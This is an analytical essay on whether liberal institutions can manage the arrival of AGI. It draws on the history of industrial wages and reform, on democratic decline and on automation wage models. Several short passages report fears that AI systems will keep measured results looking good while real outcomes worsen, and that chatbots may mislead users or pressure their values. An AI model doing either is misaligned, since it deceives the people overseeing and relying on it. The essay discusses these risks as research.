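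If voters pick new governments at random, half of which are good, but remove 70 per cent of bad governments and 30 per cent of good ones, the country will have a good government 70 per cent of the time. If only one new government in ten is good, the figure drops to 21 per cent, which is still about twice the 10 per cent it could expect if it could never change its government. This supports Goldstein and Salib's view that error correction becomes more valuable when people know less about which policies will work.

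The model depends on voters being able to tell when things are going badly. Christiano and Kulveit et al. fear that AI systems will keep measured results looking good while real ones get worse. If voters then removed good and bad governments equally often, elections would be no better than chance at selecting good governments.

Elections also cannot correct a mistake that ends elections. The legal scholar Ilya Somin (2026) thinks democracies are generally much freer and happier than other regimes, but warns in *Liberalism’s Uneasy Relationship with Democracy* that they can bring authoritarian movements to power. Suppose that in the model above, one in a hundred bad terms ends free elections. Bad governments hold office 30 per cent of the time, so the risk is 0.3 per cent per term. Over a thousand years, or 250 four-year terms, the cumulative risk is about 53 per cent.

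Many countries have lost free elections and later regained them, so the loss has not usually been permanent. The argument for lock-in is that AGI could make it permanent. Democracy's ability to correct errors is a good reason to want it in the far future, but cannot guarantee that it will last that long.

### Living with disagreement

Democracy also helps people with different values live together. Suppose a minority cares intensely about keeping the Moon wild, while most voters would mildly prefer to mine it and care much more about hospitals. In a legislature, the minority's representatives can vote for new hospitals in return for votes to protect the Moon. Rights further protect minorities by preventing an ordinary majority from deciding some matters.

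Goldstein and Salib expect this to matter more in the future. Enhanced humans, people who exist as software and many kinds of AI system may disagree more widely than people do now, and conflict between them could be more destructive. But compromise depends on each group having something to offer or some power to resist. Goldstein and Salib answer that elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to stop any group from dominating.

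Goldstein and Salib also hope that public debate can improve people's values. MacAskill worries that people will avoid moral truths that might require them to change. Goldstein and Salib reply that someone who retreats to the desert to escape unwelcome ideas may die there without followers, while someone who goes out to win converts risks being persuaded in turn. They acknowledge that this favours moral progress only if open debate tends to spread true ideas and not merely catchy ones. Their case does not depend on this hope, because they think markets can promote welfare even when people are selfish.

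### Liberalism among longtermists

Longtermists have already proposed many liberal measures. Goldstein and Salib point to MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), which recommends guarding against coups carried out with AI, giving citizens their own superintelligent advisers, and extending the rule of law to space.

Goldstein and Salib nevertheless call some longtermists "faint-hearted" liberals because, in their view, certain proposals sound liberal but might require illiberal policies in practice, such as a ban on settling space while humanity reflects on its values. In the Forethought interview, they said they would rather improve institutions step by step than design a detailed final state. The two sides agree on many particular measures but differ more about how far ordinary politics and trade can be trusted to produce them in time.

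Goldstein and Salib also accepted in the interview that AGI could make autocracy more competitive, because loyal AI officials and soldiers could replace an autocrat's human supporters. Liberal institutions could therefore serve people best, as Goldstein and Salib claim, and still lose to a rival that grows faster or fights better.

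## What history shows about liberal societies and predicted crises

Goldstein and Salib's main historical example is Karl Marx. They argue that Marx, like many longtermists today, lived at the start of radical change and identified real dangers in it, but he wrongly predicted a crisis that only a radical transition could resolve. They think people who expect AI to cause value lock-in or gradual disempowerment may be making a similar mistake. The strength of the comparison depends on how badly industrialisation hurt workers, what ended the harm, and which other crises should be considered.

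### What Marx predicted

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx expected large capitalists to ruin small ones until only a few "magnates of capital" remained. These few would keep all the gains from machinery and world trade, while everyone else became more miserable. But factories would also bring workers together and teach them to organise, and eventually the workers would revolt and take over the businesses: "The expropriators are expropriated." Marx thought this would happen with the certainty of a law of nature.

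Goldstein and Salib reply that wages today are far higher than in Marx's time, inequality is lower and more people share political power. They accept that he noticed real pressures, such as downward pressure on wages, but think he projected them forward without working out how everyone else would respond. Property rights and freedom of contract allowed industry to grow, and democratic governments then built welfare states for the people left behind by that growth.

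Marx noticed some of these responses. In *Marx’s Address for the International, 1864*, he praised the British law of 1847 that limited many factory workers to ten hours a day. He called it "the victory of a principle" because Parliament had overruled supply and demand. Although he knew that reform was possible, he still expected a revolution.

The revolutions carried out in Marx's name fit Goldstein and Salib's account quite well. The largest were in Russia and China, which were mostly agricultural and had weak liberal institutions or none. Britain, the most industrialized country of Marx's time, never had such a revolution.

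### British wages in the early industrial decades

Marx had good reason to be pessimistic about wages. In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen reports that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. If real wages had kept pace with output, they would have been about 30 per cent higher in 1840. Allen named the period after Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in 1845.

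Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. By 1900, output per worker was about 2.8 times its 1780 level and real wages were about 2.5 times theirs, so wages had mostly caught up with output. Allen estimates that workers' share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, then recovered by 1900.

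Many of the workers who lost income died before they could share in the recovery. In 1820, one in ten male workers was a handloom weaver (Allen, 2021, *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*). Weavers had prospered around 1800 because spinning machines produced cheap yarn that people still had to weave by hand. Power looms then destroyed their earnings. A weaver who was 25 in 1805 would have been 60 in 1840, when average wages were only beginning their long rise.

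Lace-making shows how unevenly machines could affect workers in a single industry. At the start of the nineteenth century, thousands of women made lace at home, and it cost 100 shillings a square yard. By the 1850s, steam-powered machines had cut the price to sixpence, a fall of 99.5 per cent. The men who ran the machines formed a union and earned high wages, but the women who had made lace at home lost their trade.

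Industrial towns were also unhealthy. The Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work* puts life expectancy at birth in the 1810s at 32.5 years in large towns and 43.3 in the countryside. Fifty years later, when wages had begun to recover, it had risen to only 33 in large towns, compared with 46.5 in the countryside.

### How large the gap was

Economic historians disagree about how far wages fell behind output per worker. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) uses newer estimates of national output and finds a smaller gap, especially at first. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by about 16 per cent and real earnings by about 12 per cent. He also cites higher estimates of wage growth by Gregory Clark and by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, though he sees no good reason to prefer them. The table compares the figures for the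 period Allen made famous.

| Estimate for Britain, 1780–1840 | Growth |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, as Allen reports it | 46% |
| Output per worker, on the newer figures that Crafts uses | 38% |
| Real wages, as Allen reports them | 12% |
| Real wages, with Allen's own cost-of-living index | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

On the two highest wage estimates, workers roughly kept pace with output or did better. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing.

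Crafts also denies that workers' share of national income fell over the period as a whole. He calculates that share by comparing wages with the prices of what the economy produced. Allen had to use the prices of what workers bought, because good figures for output prices did not yet exist. The difference matters because British factory goods such as cotton cloth were becoming much cheaper, so a weekly wage could be worth more and more cloth to an employer while buying the worker little more bread. On Crafts's figures, profits rose from 17 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but mainly at the expense of landlords.

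If Crafts is right, Marx and Engels exaggerated how far industrialists gained at workers' expense. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year before 1830, and Crafts concludes that the episode is not an example of rapid technical change that badly reduced labour's share. If so, liberal institutions had a smaller problem to correct, and the episode is weaker evidence of how they would cope with a large one.

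### Why wages recovered

Allen explains the recovery mainly by investment. New machines and growing towns needed a great deal of capital, which was scarce, so profits rose. Owners saved and invested part of those profits. By about the middle of the century, Britain had enough capital for further gains in productivity to raise wages too. Population growth had delayed this, because each additional worker needed housing and equipment. When Allen runs his model without population growth, wages lag only slightly behind output.

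Allen's model has no elections, unions or factory laws, yet it reproduces the timing of the recovery. It therefore supports Goldstein and Salib's confidence in markets more than their claim about democracy. A model can fit the data and still omit a cause that mattered, but wages, at least, might have risen without much pressure from voters.

The recovery also depended on machines needing people to work with them. In Allen's model, if labour became 10 per cent more expensive relative to capital, employers would increase capital per worker by only about 2 per cent. New investment therefore created demand for workers, but investment in machines that could do a whole job alone might not.

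In his later paper, Allen describes a second period in which wages fell behind. American output per worker has grown since 1973, but the average income of employees has barely risen. British wages grew in the 1970s and 1980s and then almost stopped growing. Allen sees a similar cause in both periods. Factories were replacing cottage industry around 1800, and services were replacing manufacturing in the late twentieth century. Earnings leave out public services and many benefits, so living standards may have risen more than his figures suggest. Even so, this second gap has lasted about half a century in countries where almost every adult citizen can vote.

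### How long reform took

Britain in 1800 had a parliament, independent courts and strong property rights, but very few voters. Even after the reform of 1832, only about one man in five could vote. Early industrial Britain therefore had only some of what Goldstein and Salib call liberal institutions. Democracy was one of the reforms people had to win, and winning it took most of a century.

| Problem | Main steps towards correcting it | Time from first to last |
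|---|---|---|
| Long hours in British factories | Limits for apprentices in 1802, factory inspectors in 1833, ten-hour day for women and young people in textile mills in 1847 | 45 years |
| British ban on trade unions | Ban in 1799, repeal in 1824, secure legal status in 1871 | 72 years |
| Few British voters | Reforms in 1832, 1867 and 1884, votes for all men and some women in 1918, equal voting rights in 1928 | 96 years |
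| Poverty in old age and sickness in Britain | State pensions in 1908, health and unemployment insurance in 1911, National Health Service in 1948 | 40 years |
| Standard Oil's dominance in the United States | Company founded in 1870, antitrust law in 1890, break-up in 1911 | 41 years |

The Chartists, a mass movement of British workers, published six demands in 1838. Parliament eventually granted five of them, including the secret ballot in 1872, pay for members of Parliament in 1911 and votes for all men in 1918. It never agreed to the sixth, annual elections. The movement succeeded in the long run, but almost none of its original supporters lived to vote under the system they had demanded.

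Today's democracies have an advantage over Britain in 1800, because workers who lose their jobs to AI can already vote, join unions and claim benefits. Goldstein and Salib can fairly argue that correction should be quicker this time.

### Standard Oil and U.S. Steel

Goldstein and Salib use Standard Oil and U.S. Steel to argue that an early lead need not last. Standard Oil controlled about 90 per cent of American oil refining within about ten years of its founding. The federal government sued the company in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered it to split into 34 parts. By then its share of refining had fallen to roughly two-thirds, partly because new oil fields in Texas had brought in competitors.

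U.S. Steel is a better test of what markets can do alone, since the Supreme Court refused to break it up in 1920. The company made about two-thirds of American steel when it was formed in 1901, but lost market share to its rivals over the following decades.

The break-up of Standard Oil restored competition, but it also made the company's founder, John D. Rockefeller, much richer, because he kept his shares in the new companies and those shares rose in value. Two of the largest companies, later called Exxon and Mobil, merged in 1999. The example supports the claim that monopolies can lose their markets, but not that the wealth they create will also spread out.

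Wealth became much less concentrated in the twentieth century. The richest 1 per cent of people in Britain owned roughly 70 per cent of private wealth before the First World War and roughly 20 per cent by the 1980s. Little of this fall took place in the half-century after Marx published *Capital*. Most of it came after 1914, during decades of war, high taxes and universal suffrage, so the cause is hard to isolate.

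### Why governments helped workers

Elections are the explanation that would best support Goldstein and Salib's argument. Britain introduced state pensions and national insurance after most men had gained the vote in 1884, and while a new Labour Party was competing for working-class support. Elections explain the earlier reforms less well. Few factory workers could vote in 1847, when Parliament limited working hours. Some of the landowners who voted for the limit wanted revenge on the factory owners, who had helped to abolish tariffs on imported grain the year before. Workers benefited from this dispute between landowners and factory owners, although many employers evaded the law.

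Germany, which was not a liberal democracy, created social insurance before Britain did. Its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, introduced insurance against sickness in 1883, industrial accidents in 1884, and old age and disability in 1889. German men elected a parliament, but the emperor chose the chancellor, and parliament could not dismiss him. Bismarck had banned socialist organisations in 1878 and hoped that insurance would win workers away from them. Elections may still have mattered, because socialist candidates kept winning seats despite the ban, and the results regularly showed Bismarck how large the threat was.

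Bismarck's motives suggest that rulers also make concessions because they fear revolution. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have developed a formal model of this idea. The British reform of 1832 followed serious riots. But Parliament rejected huge Chartist petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848, and the government called out troops and special constables. Fear can lead a government to share power or to strengthen its police, and its choice may depend on which is less of a burden.

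Workers could also strike. By 1914, British unions had about four million members, and employers who needed those workers had to bargain with them. But in lace-making, only the men who operated the new machines could stop production by striking, because the women whom the machines had replaced no longer had any work to withhold.

War gave governments another reason to share wealth. *Taxing the Rich* (2016), by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, examines taxes in twenty countries over two centuries. It finds that taxes on the rich rose most in countries that fought the world wars with mass armies. High inequality or a wide franchise was not usually enough to make governments tax the rich heavily. Many people thought that if the state was conscripting young men, it was only fair to "conscript" wealth as well. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 per cent in 1913 to 77 per cent in 1918,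 and reached 94 per cent in 1944.

The wars also brought wider voting rights, stronger unions and fear of communism, so it is difficult to separate the effects of these changes on taxes from those of war itself. Scheve and Stasavage try to do so by comparing countries that mobilised mass armies with countries that did not. Britain raised taxes on the rich in its 1909 budget, before the First World War, partly to pay for pensions. Taxing the rich therefore did not require war, but war probably explains why rates rose so far.

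Strikes, revolts and mass armies gave people influence because employers and governments needed them as workers and soldiers. If AI could do the work of factory hands, clerks and soldiers, all three sources of pressure would weaken, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. People would then have to rely on elections alone for the influence that these pressures once helped them gain.

Pensioners offer some evidence that elections could protect people who neither work nor fight. Few pensioners work and almost none fight, yet pensions are among the largest items of public spending in most rich democracies. However, many pensioners paid into the system when they worked, and younger voters support pensions partly because they expect to need them. An electorate in which hardly anyone had ever worked would be new.

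### Where liberal states failed

The United States had elections, separated powers and a bill of rights while slavery expanded, and nearly four million people were enslaved there in 1860. After Abraham Lincoln, who opposed the spread of slavery, won that year's presidential election, Southern states left the union instead of waiting for the next election. The civil war that followed killed at least 620,000 soldiers. It ended slavery 76 years after the constitution took effect, and most Black Southerners waited another century for secure voting rights.

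Other governments ended forced labour without a civil war. Britain's Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of its empire in 1833, though it compensated the owners and not the people they had enslaved. In 1861, the year the American Civil War began, the Russian tsar freed about 23 million serfs by decree. The contrast between Russia and the United States counts against the idea that elections are always the less violent way to correct an error, though one comparison cannot settle whether autocracy or democracy is better.

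Liberal states also ruled other peoples without their consent. Britain extended the vote at home while it governed India. It held power in Bengal from 1757 to 1947, and a famine there killed two to three million people in 1943. Colonies also helped make Britain's economic success possible. Allen lists the empire among the huge markets that sustained British industry from the 1860s onwards, when wages were rising. A history of how Britain treated its workers therefore leaves out some of the people who bore the burden of those workers' progress.

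In both cases, the people who suffered most could not vote. Elections give governments a much stronger reason to correct mistakes that hurt voters than mistakes that hurt other people. Future generations and AI systems with interests of their own would be in a similar position, unless today's voters chose to protect them.

Having the vote did not always protect people either. Between the world wars, authoritarian rule replaced democracy or its beginnings in more than a dozen European countries, including Italy, Poland, Germany, Austria and Spain. Germany had universal suffrage, strong unions, a welfare state and advanced industry, but Hitler was legally appointed chancellor in January 1933 and was a dictator within months. West Germany, Italy and Austria regained democracy after foreign armies defeated the dictatorships. Portugal and Spain did not regain it until the 1970s, and Poland did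 not until 1989. Elections did not end the dictatorship in Germany, and the recovery of democracy there depended on stronger countries that Hitler did not control.

Climate change is a slower failure. Scientific advisers warned the American president about carbon dioxide in 1965, and governments signed a climate treaty in 1992. Yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990. Liberal democracies are only partly to blame, since China is the largest emitter. Some democracies have made large cuts, and Britain has roughly halved its emissions since 1990. But voters pay for cuts now, while many of the benefits go to foreigners or people not yet born. Climate change is therefore a closer parallel to longtermist concerns than the low wages of British factory workers, who could protest on their own behalf.

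### The recent decline of democracy

Liberal institutions can manage the arrival of powerful AI only if they are still working when it comes. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, measures their condition with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Its main index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with free expression, civil liberties and checks on the government. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), V-Dem's latest annual survey, counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025.

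| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries becoming more autocratic | 12 | 44 |
| Countries becoming more democratic | 27 | 18 |
| Share of world population in autocracies | 50% | 74% |
| Share of world population in liberal democracies | 17% | 7% |

The size of the decline depends on how one measures it. If every country counts equally, the average score has fallen by 10 per cent since 2012 and is back at its 1995 level. Weighted by population, it has fallen by 30 per cent since 2003 and is back at its 1978 level. V-Dem classes India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people, as an autocracy. If it classed India as a democracy, the share of people living in autocracies would be about 56 per cent instead of 74. The scores also rest partly on experts' judgements, which general pessimism could affect.

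The United States matters especially because several leading AI companies are American. Nord and colleagues no longer class it as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for more than fifty years. Their measure of how far Congress constrains the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over a century, while their measures of American elections remained stable. On this evidence, American voters can still replace their government, but the president faces much weaker checks between elections.

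Of the 18 countries that are becoming more democratic, 10 are reversing a recent decline. Nord and colleagues also find that 70 per cent of autocracies that begin to democratise become democracies. But 20 of the 44 countries now in decline had recently become more democratic. Countries seem able to lose democracy and, so far, to regain it. This is evidence against the claim that lock-in has already happened, and also against the assumption that liberal institutions will be strong when societies most need them.

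### What past recoveries imply about future crises

Goldstein and Salib credit liberal institutions with bringing humanity through five great changes: industrialisation, the spread of electricity, the arrival of nuclear technology, and the digital and information revolutions. One simple way to turn such a record into a forecast is Laplace's rule of succession. It starts from the assumption that every success rate is equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the chance of success next time is

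(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

If liberal societies managed all five of these changes well, Laplace's rule of succession gives them a 6/7 chance, or about 86 per cent, of managing the next one. If the record also includes two failures, such as American slavery and the collapse of democracies between the wars, the chance falls to 6/9, or 67 per cent. The rule treats every crisis as equally hard, which is plainly untrue, so these figures are useful mainly for showing how little five cases can prove and how much the estimate depends on the choice of cases.

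Goldstein and Salib chose a prediction of crisis that failed, but others have come true. Lincoln warned in 1858 that the United States could not remain half slave and half free, and the civil war began less than three years later. A fair test would collect such predictions regardless of how they turned out, then count how many liberal societies avoided the crisis. Goldstein and Salib do not attempt this count, which would be hard because predictions are often vague and people remember the most famous ones.

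Survivorship can distort the record too. Most people who now write about the success of liberal institutions live in countries where those institutions survived. A German writing in 1935 would have drawn a different lesson from the previous twenty years. The distortion is complete for a danger that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record the failure. If the risk of a civilisation-ending nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year since 1945, the chance of surviving for 80 years would have been 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 per cent. Survival so far is therefore compatible with a risk that would probably destroy civilisation within a few centuries.

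A warning can also fail as a prediction because people act on it. In 1974, two chemists warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments acted on the warning in 1987 by agreeing to cut production of the gases, and the layer is now recovering. Marx's prediction may have failed for a similar reason, since Bismarck built social insurance partly to weaken the movement that Marx had inspired. If so, the history of industrialisation gives even those who expect liberal societies to cope a reason to take warnings about AI seriously. Goldstein and Salib could accept this, since they say that their argument is not one for complacency.

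Defenders of liberal institutions are also making a comparative claim, so failures of liberal states refute it only if other systems would have done better. Some did much worse. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people in a country with no free press to expose it and no opposition able to replace the government. Liberal states have a good record of noticing and reversing mistakes that harm many of their own voters, which is enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to replace their institutions.

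This history does not establish that liberal societies can prevent an irreversible disaster. In all the successes it includes, the problem could still be fixed after a long delay. On Allen's figures, British workers waited about sixty years before their wages began to rise in line with output. Americans waited four decades for the break-up of Standard Oil.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a society has a 3 per cent chance each year of correcting a serious mistake. Over a century, the chance that it does so is

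1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

If the mistake becomes permanent after ten years, the chance of correcting it in time is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26 per cent.

A society with a 3 per cent chance each year of correcting a mistake has a 95 per cent chance of correcting it within a century, but only a 26 per cent chance within ten years. Its historical record on reversible mistakes would look excellent even though it would usually fail to correct one within ten years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could make some mistakes permanent, and Goldstein and Salib doubt that any institution would become powerful enough to do this. The history of wages, votes and monopolies cannot settle that disagreement, because none of those problems had to be solved by a fixed date.

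## Whether human work and judgement will still be needed

Allen argues that British wages recovered in the nineteenth century partly because the new machines needed people to work with them. Goldstein and Salib expect liberal economies to keep finding uses for people, often in ways that nobody can foresee. They point out that no one in the age of coal could have imagined that mining jobs might one day give way to jobs for ultrasound technicians. Whether this can continue depends mainly on whether some valuable work remains that machines cannot do, or cannot do cheaply enough.

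### Why wages could rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Korinek and Suh divide human work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of figures needs almost none, while walking over uneven ground needs a lot. As computing improves, machines can do tasks further up the ranking.

Korinek and Suh treat each new occupation as a new combination of old tasks, so in their account new occupations do not escape this process. For example, writing instructions for AI systems involves reading, writing and evaluating, which people did long before AI. On this view, ultrasound technicians have jobs because machines could not do some of their tasks, not because the occupation was new.

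Korinek and Suh assume that tasks complement one another, so doing more of one is of little use without doing more of the others. When machines take over some tasks, the remaining ones limit production, which makes human work more valuable. But displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, which makes human work less valuable. The first effect is initially stronger, but the second later outweighs it.

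Suppose that an economy has *K* units of machinery and *L* units of labour. Workers lose their advantage over machines when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

*K* / (*K* + *L*).

With ten units of machinery for every unit of labour, this happens at 10/11, or about 91 per cent. After that, a worker earns only as much as the machinery that could replace them. The table shows this example for tasks that are very poor substitutes for one another, with output and wages both starting at 1.

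| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Nearly 100% |
| 70% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise almost sevenfold and then fall by 85 per cent, while output keeps growing. The fall happens before machines can do everything, mostly as automation rises from 82 to 91 per cent. Someone who saw only the first four rows would expect automation to be very good for workers.

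The typical household in this model both owns the machinery and supplies the labour, so its total income ends up eleven times higher. The income of a person who owned no machinery would return to its starting level.

### The race between automation and investment

The example keeps the amount of machinery fixed. In practice, automation makes machinery more profitable, so people build more of it, which raises wages as long as some tasks still need people. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases.

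| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | They grow indefinitely, at about 2 per cent a year |
| Machines can do every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Machines can do every task within 5 years | They collapse after about three years |
| A burst of automation leaves many hard tasks for people | They collapse, then start to recover after about nine years |

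Faster automation can speed up wage growth, but only up to a point. With the figures Korinek and Suh use, long-run wage growth is fastest when machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. At 15 per cent a year, wages still grow by 6 per cent. Above 18 per cent, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse, even though some tasks always remain for people.

These thresholds depend on a generous assumption, that machinery able to do everything would produce half its own value in output every year. A lower return would slow investment, so a slower pace of automation would be enough to make wages collapse. The model also cannot be used to determine whether the supply of hard tasks will run out. Korinek and Suh consider both possibilities, and note that the human brain has finite computing capacity, which is a reason to think the supply will run out.

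### Spending on what machines cannot do

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol drew attention to work that resists automation. A string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in 1800, while a factory worker produces far more than one did then. Orchestras still have to raise musicians' pay, or the musicians will take other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with factory goods, and people who keep going spend more of their income on them.

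Suppose a family always buys one unit of manufactured goods for each hour of nursing care, and at first the two cost the same. Half of its spending then goes on care. If goods become ten times cheaper, care's share rises to 91 per cent, and if they become a hundred times cheaper, it rises to 99 per cent.

Korinek and Suh's model already includes this effect, which is why wages rise so much in the upper rows of the first table. The effect stops protecting workers when too little human work is left to employ everyone who wants it. Hospitals might pay nurses more every year while nurses are scarce, but they would not need to if half the workforce retrained as nurses. The existence of a few jobs that AI cannot do is therefore not enough to show that wages will stay high.

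People might also prefer a human even when a machine could do the work. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after full automation became technically possible.

Even a fairly weak preference for human-made services could be enough to keep workers' total earnings above today's level. If the economy became a hundred times larger and people spent 5 per cent of their income on these services, the workers who provided them would earn five times today's total output. That is about eight times what all workers earn now, if workers now receive 60 per cent of output.

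That total could still go to very few people. Computers have been better at chess than the best humans since the late 1990s, and audiences still follow human champions, but few players make a good living. In another version of Korinek and Suh's model, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers earns more and more while automation destroys the value of most people's labour. The preference for humans might also fade among people who grew up with AI teachers and entertainers.

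### What comparative advantage guarantees

Goldstein and Salib use comparative advantage to argue that unequal civilisations would still trade. The same principle implies that people could find paid work even if AI were better at everything.

Suppose that an AI system on one server can either answer 20 customer calls an hour or do research worth $200 an hour. A person can answer five calls an hour and cannot do the research. Each hour that the person spends on calls frees a quarter of an hour of server time, which the company can use for $50 worth of research. The most that an employer would pay is therefore

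(5 / 20) × $200 = $50 an hour.

A person's wage can be no higher than what the computing power they free up would earn elsewhere. The wage in this example is high because servers are scarce. If a server costs only $2 an hour to build and run, companies will keep adding servers until an extra hour of computing earns about $2, and the person's wage will fall to 50 cents an hour. If better software also lets the AI system answer 200 calls an hour, the wage will fall to 5 cents.

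Whether 50 cents an hour is enough to live on depends on prices. Ten hours' work would pay for a day's food that cost $3. But AI companies also need land and energy, and if they bid up the prices of both until a day's food cost $8, the same work would no longer pay for it. Comparative advantage means that both sides do better by trading than by not trading, but it doesn't set a minimum for what either side earns. Only people who owned farmland could stop trading and grow their own food.

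The decline of working horses is a warning for human workers. After tractors arrived, horses remained relatively good at some jobs, but the work of most horses was no longer worth the cost of their feed. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960. Unlike horses, people can own land and machines, and can vote to tax those who own more.

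Korinek and Suh also add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, to their most hopeful scenario, with a tenth of all income going to its owners. Wages then peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years workers are no longer scarcer than machines, even though some tasks still need people. The fixed supply limits how much machinery is worth building, so investment falls behind automation. This version leaves out new inventions. When Korinek and Suh let machines speed up research, wages and the returns to capital both rise, so better technology might offset the shortage.

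### American workers in late 2026

American workers received 52.7 per cent of the output of businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts the share at 63.9 per cent in early 2000.

Most of the other figures look ordinary. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent and hourly pay by 0.7 per cent after inflation. Since late 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, slightly above its 2.2 per cent average since 1947. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job-search company Indeed, describes the recent growth as partly a recovery from a slump that followed a surge in hiring in 2022.

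AI can't have started the decline in workers' share of US national income, because chatbots came into wide use only in late 2022. The Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr dates the decline to 2001, after decades in which the share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

Prices explain much of the latest fall. Workers' share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by its price. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in September that American businesses' labour costs per unit rose by 1.4 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while the prices of their output rose by 4.7 per cent. Together, these changes reduce workers' share by about 3 per cent of its previous level. Profits also grew quickly, by $400.9 billion in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Prices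 can rise faster than labour costs because AI replaces workers, but also because energy is expensive, competition is weak or chips are in short supply.

### Why 60 per cent and 49.6 per cent are different measures

Kulveit and colleagues cite a labour share of about 60 per cent of GDP. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives 49.6 per cent for the third quarter of 2026. The difference between these figures does not show that workers' share fell by ten percentage points between the two publications.

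The 49.6 per cent is employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, which is everything that people and companies earn from production. It leaves out what self-employed people earn by working. Figures near 60 per cent usually include an estimate of those earnings. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, makes its estimate by assuming that self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector.

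The result also depends on which total is used. Gross domestic income and GDP are equal in theory, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a total that leaves out government, non-profit organisations and households, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves.

Labour's measured share of income can change with the definition used, even when nothing changes for workers. For example, an economy might have a total income of 100, of which employees receive 50, self-employed people earn 7 by working, homeowners' notional rent is 10, and the rest is profit and other income. Labour's share is 50 per cent if it includes only employees, 57 per cent if it also includes the self-employed, and 63 per cent if notional rent is then left out of total income (57 / 90).

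Comparisons over time must therefore use a single series. The Bureau of Labor Statistics series shows that labour's share has fallen by about 11 percentage points since early 2000. The 49.6 per cent figure comes from a different series, which goes back to 1929, and 2026 is on course to be the first year in that series with a share below half. International Business Times notes that a smaller share does not necessarily mean lower pay, because profits have grown faster than pay.

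### Jobs and layoffs

There is little sign of mass unemployment. International Business Times reports that weekly claims for unemployment benefits have dropped to their lowest level in decades. Some companies attribute layoffs to AI, but their announcements are a poor measure of its effects. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and those that use AI to avoid hiring have no layoffs to announce.

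Barr thinks conditions could still change. According to HR Grapevine's *'Jobless boom'* (2026), he described three possible outcomes for the labour market in February 2026, including a "jobless boom" in which productivity accelerates while large parts of the workforce have nothing to do. He thought the evidence so far pointed to gradual change. In a Federal Reserve speech in July, he added that earlier technologies such as electricity and the personal computer could do large and lasting harm to the workers they displaced.

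Today's figures fit several of Korinek and Suh's scenarios. Pay is rising while workers' share of income is falling, as happens in their model shortly before wages peak. But the same combination was common in the United States for two decades before AI could have caused it.

### Handing over judgement

People can keep their jobs and still stop making their own decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic during the study, and their co-authors Douglas and Duvenaud also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

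On one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. Suppose someone has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might tell them, wrongly, that the land is only scrub, pressure them into putting economic growth above nature, or write a letter to the planners that misstates their opinion.

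Losing a skill does not count by itself. A driver who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer find the way without it still gets where they want to go. Taking advice does not count either, unless it leads to one of the three problems.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used Claude models to sort conversations by severity and looked separately for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret.

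| What the chatbot could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs of actual harm, share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
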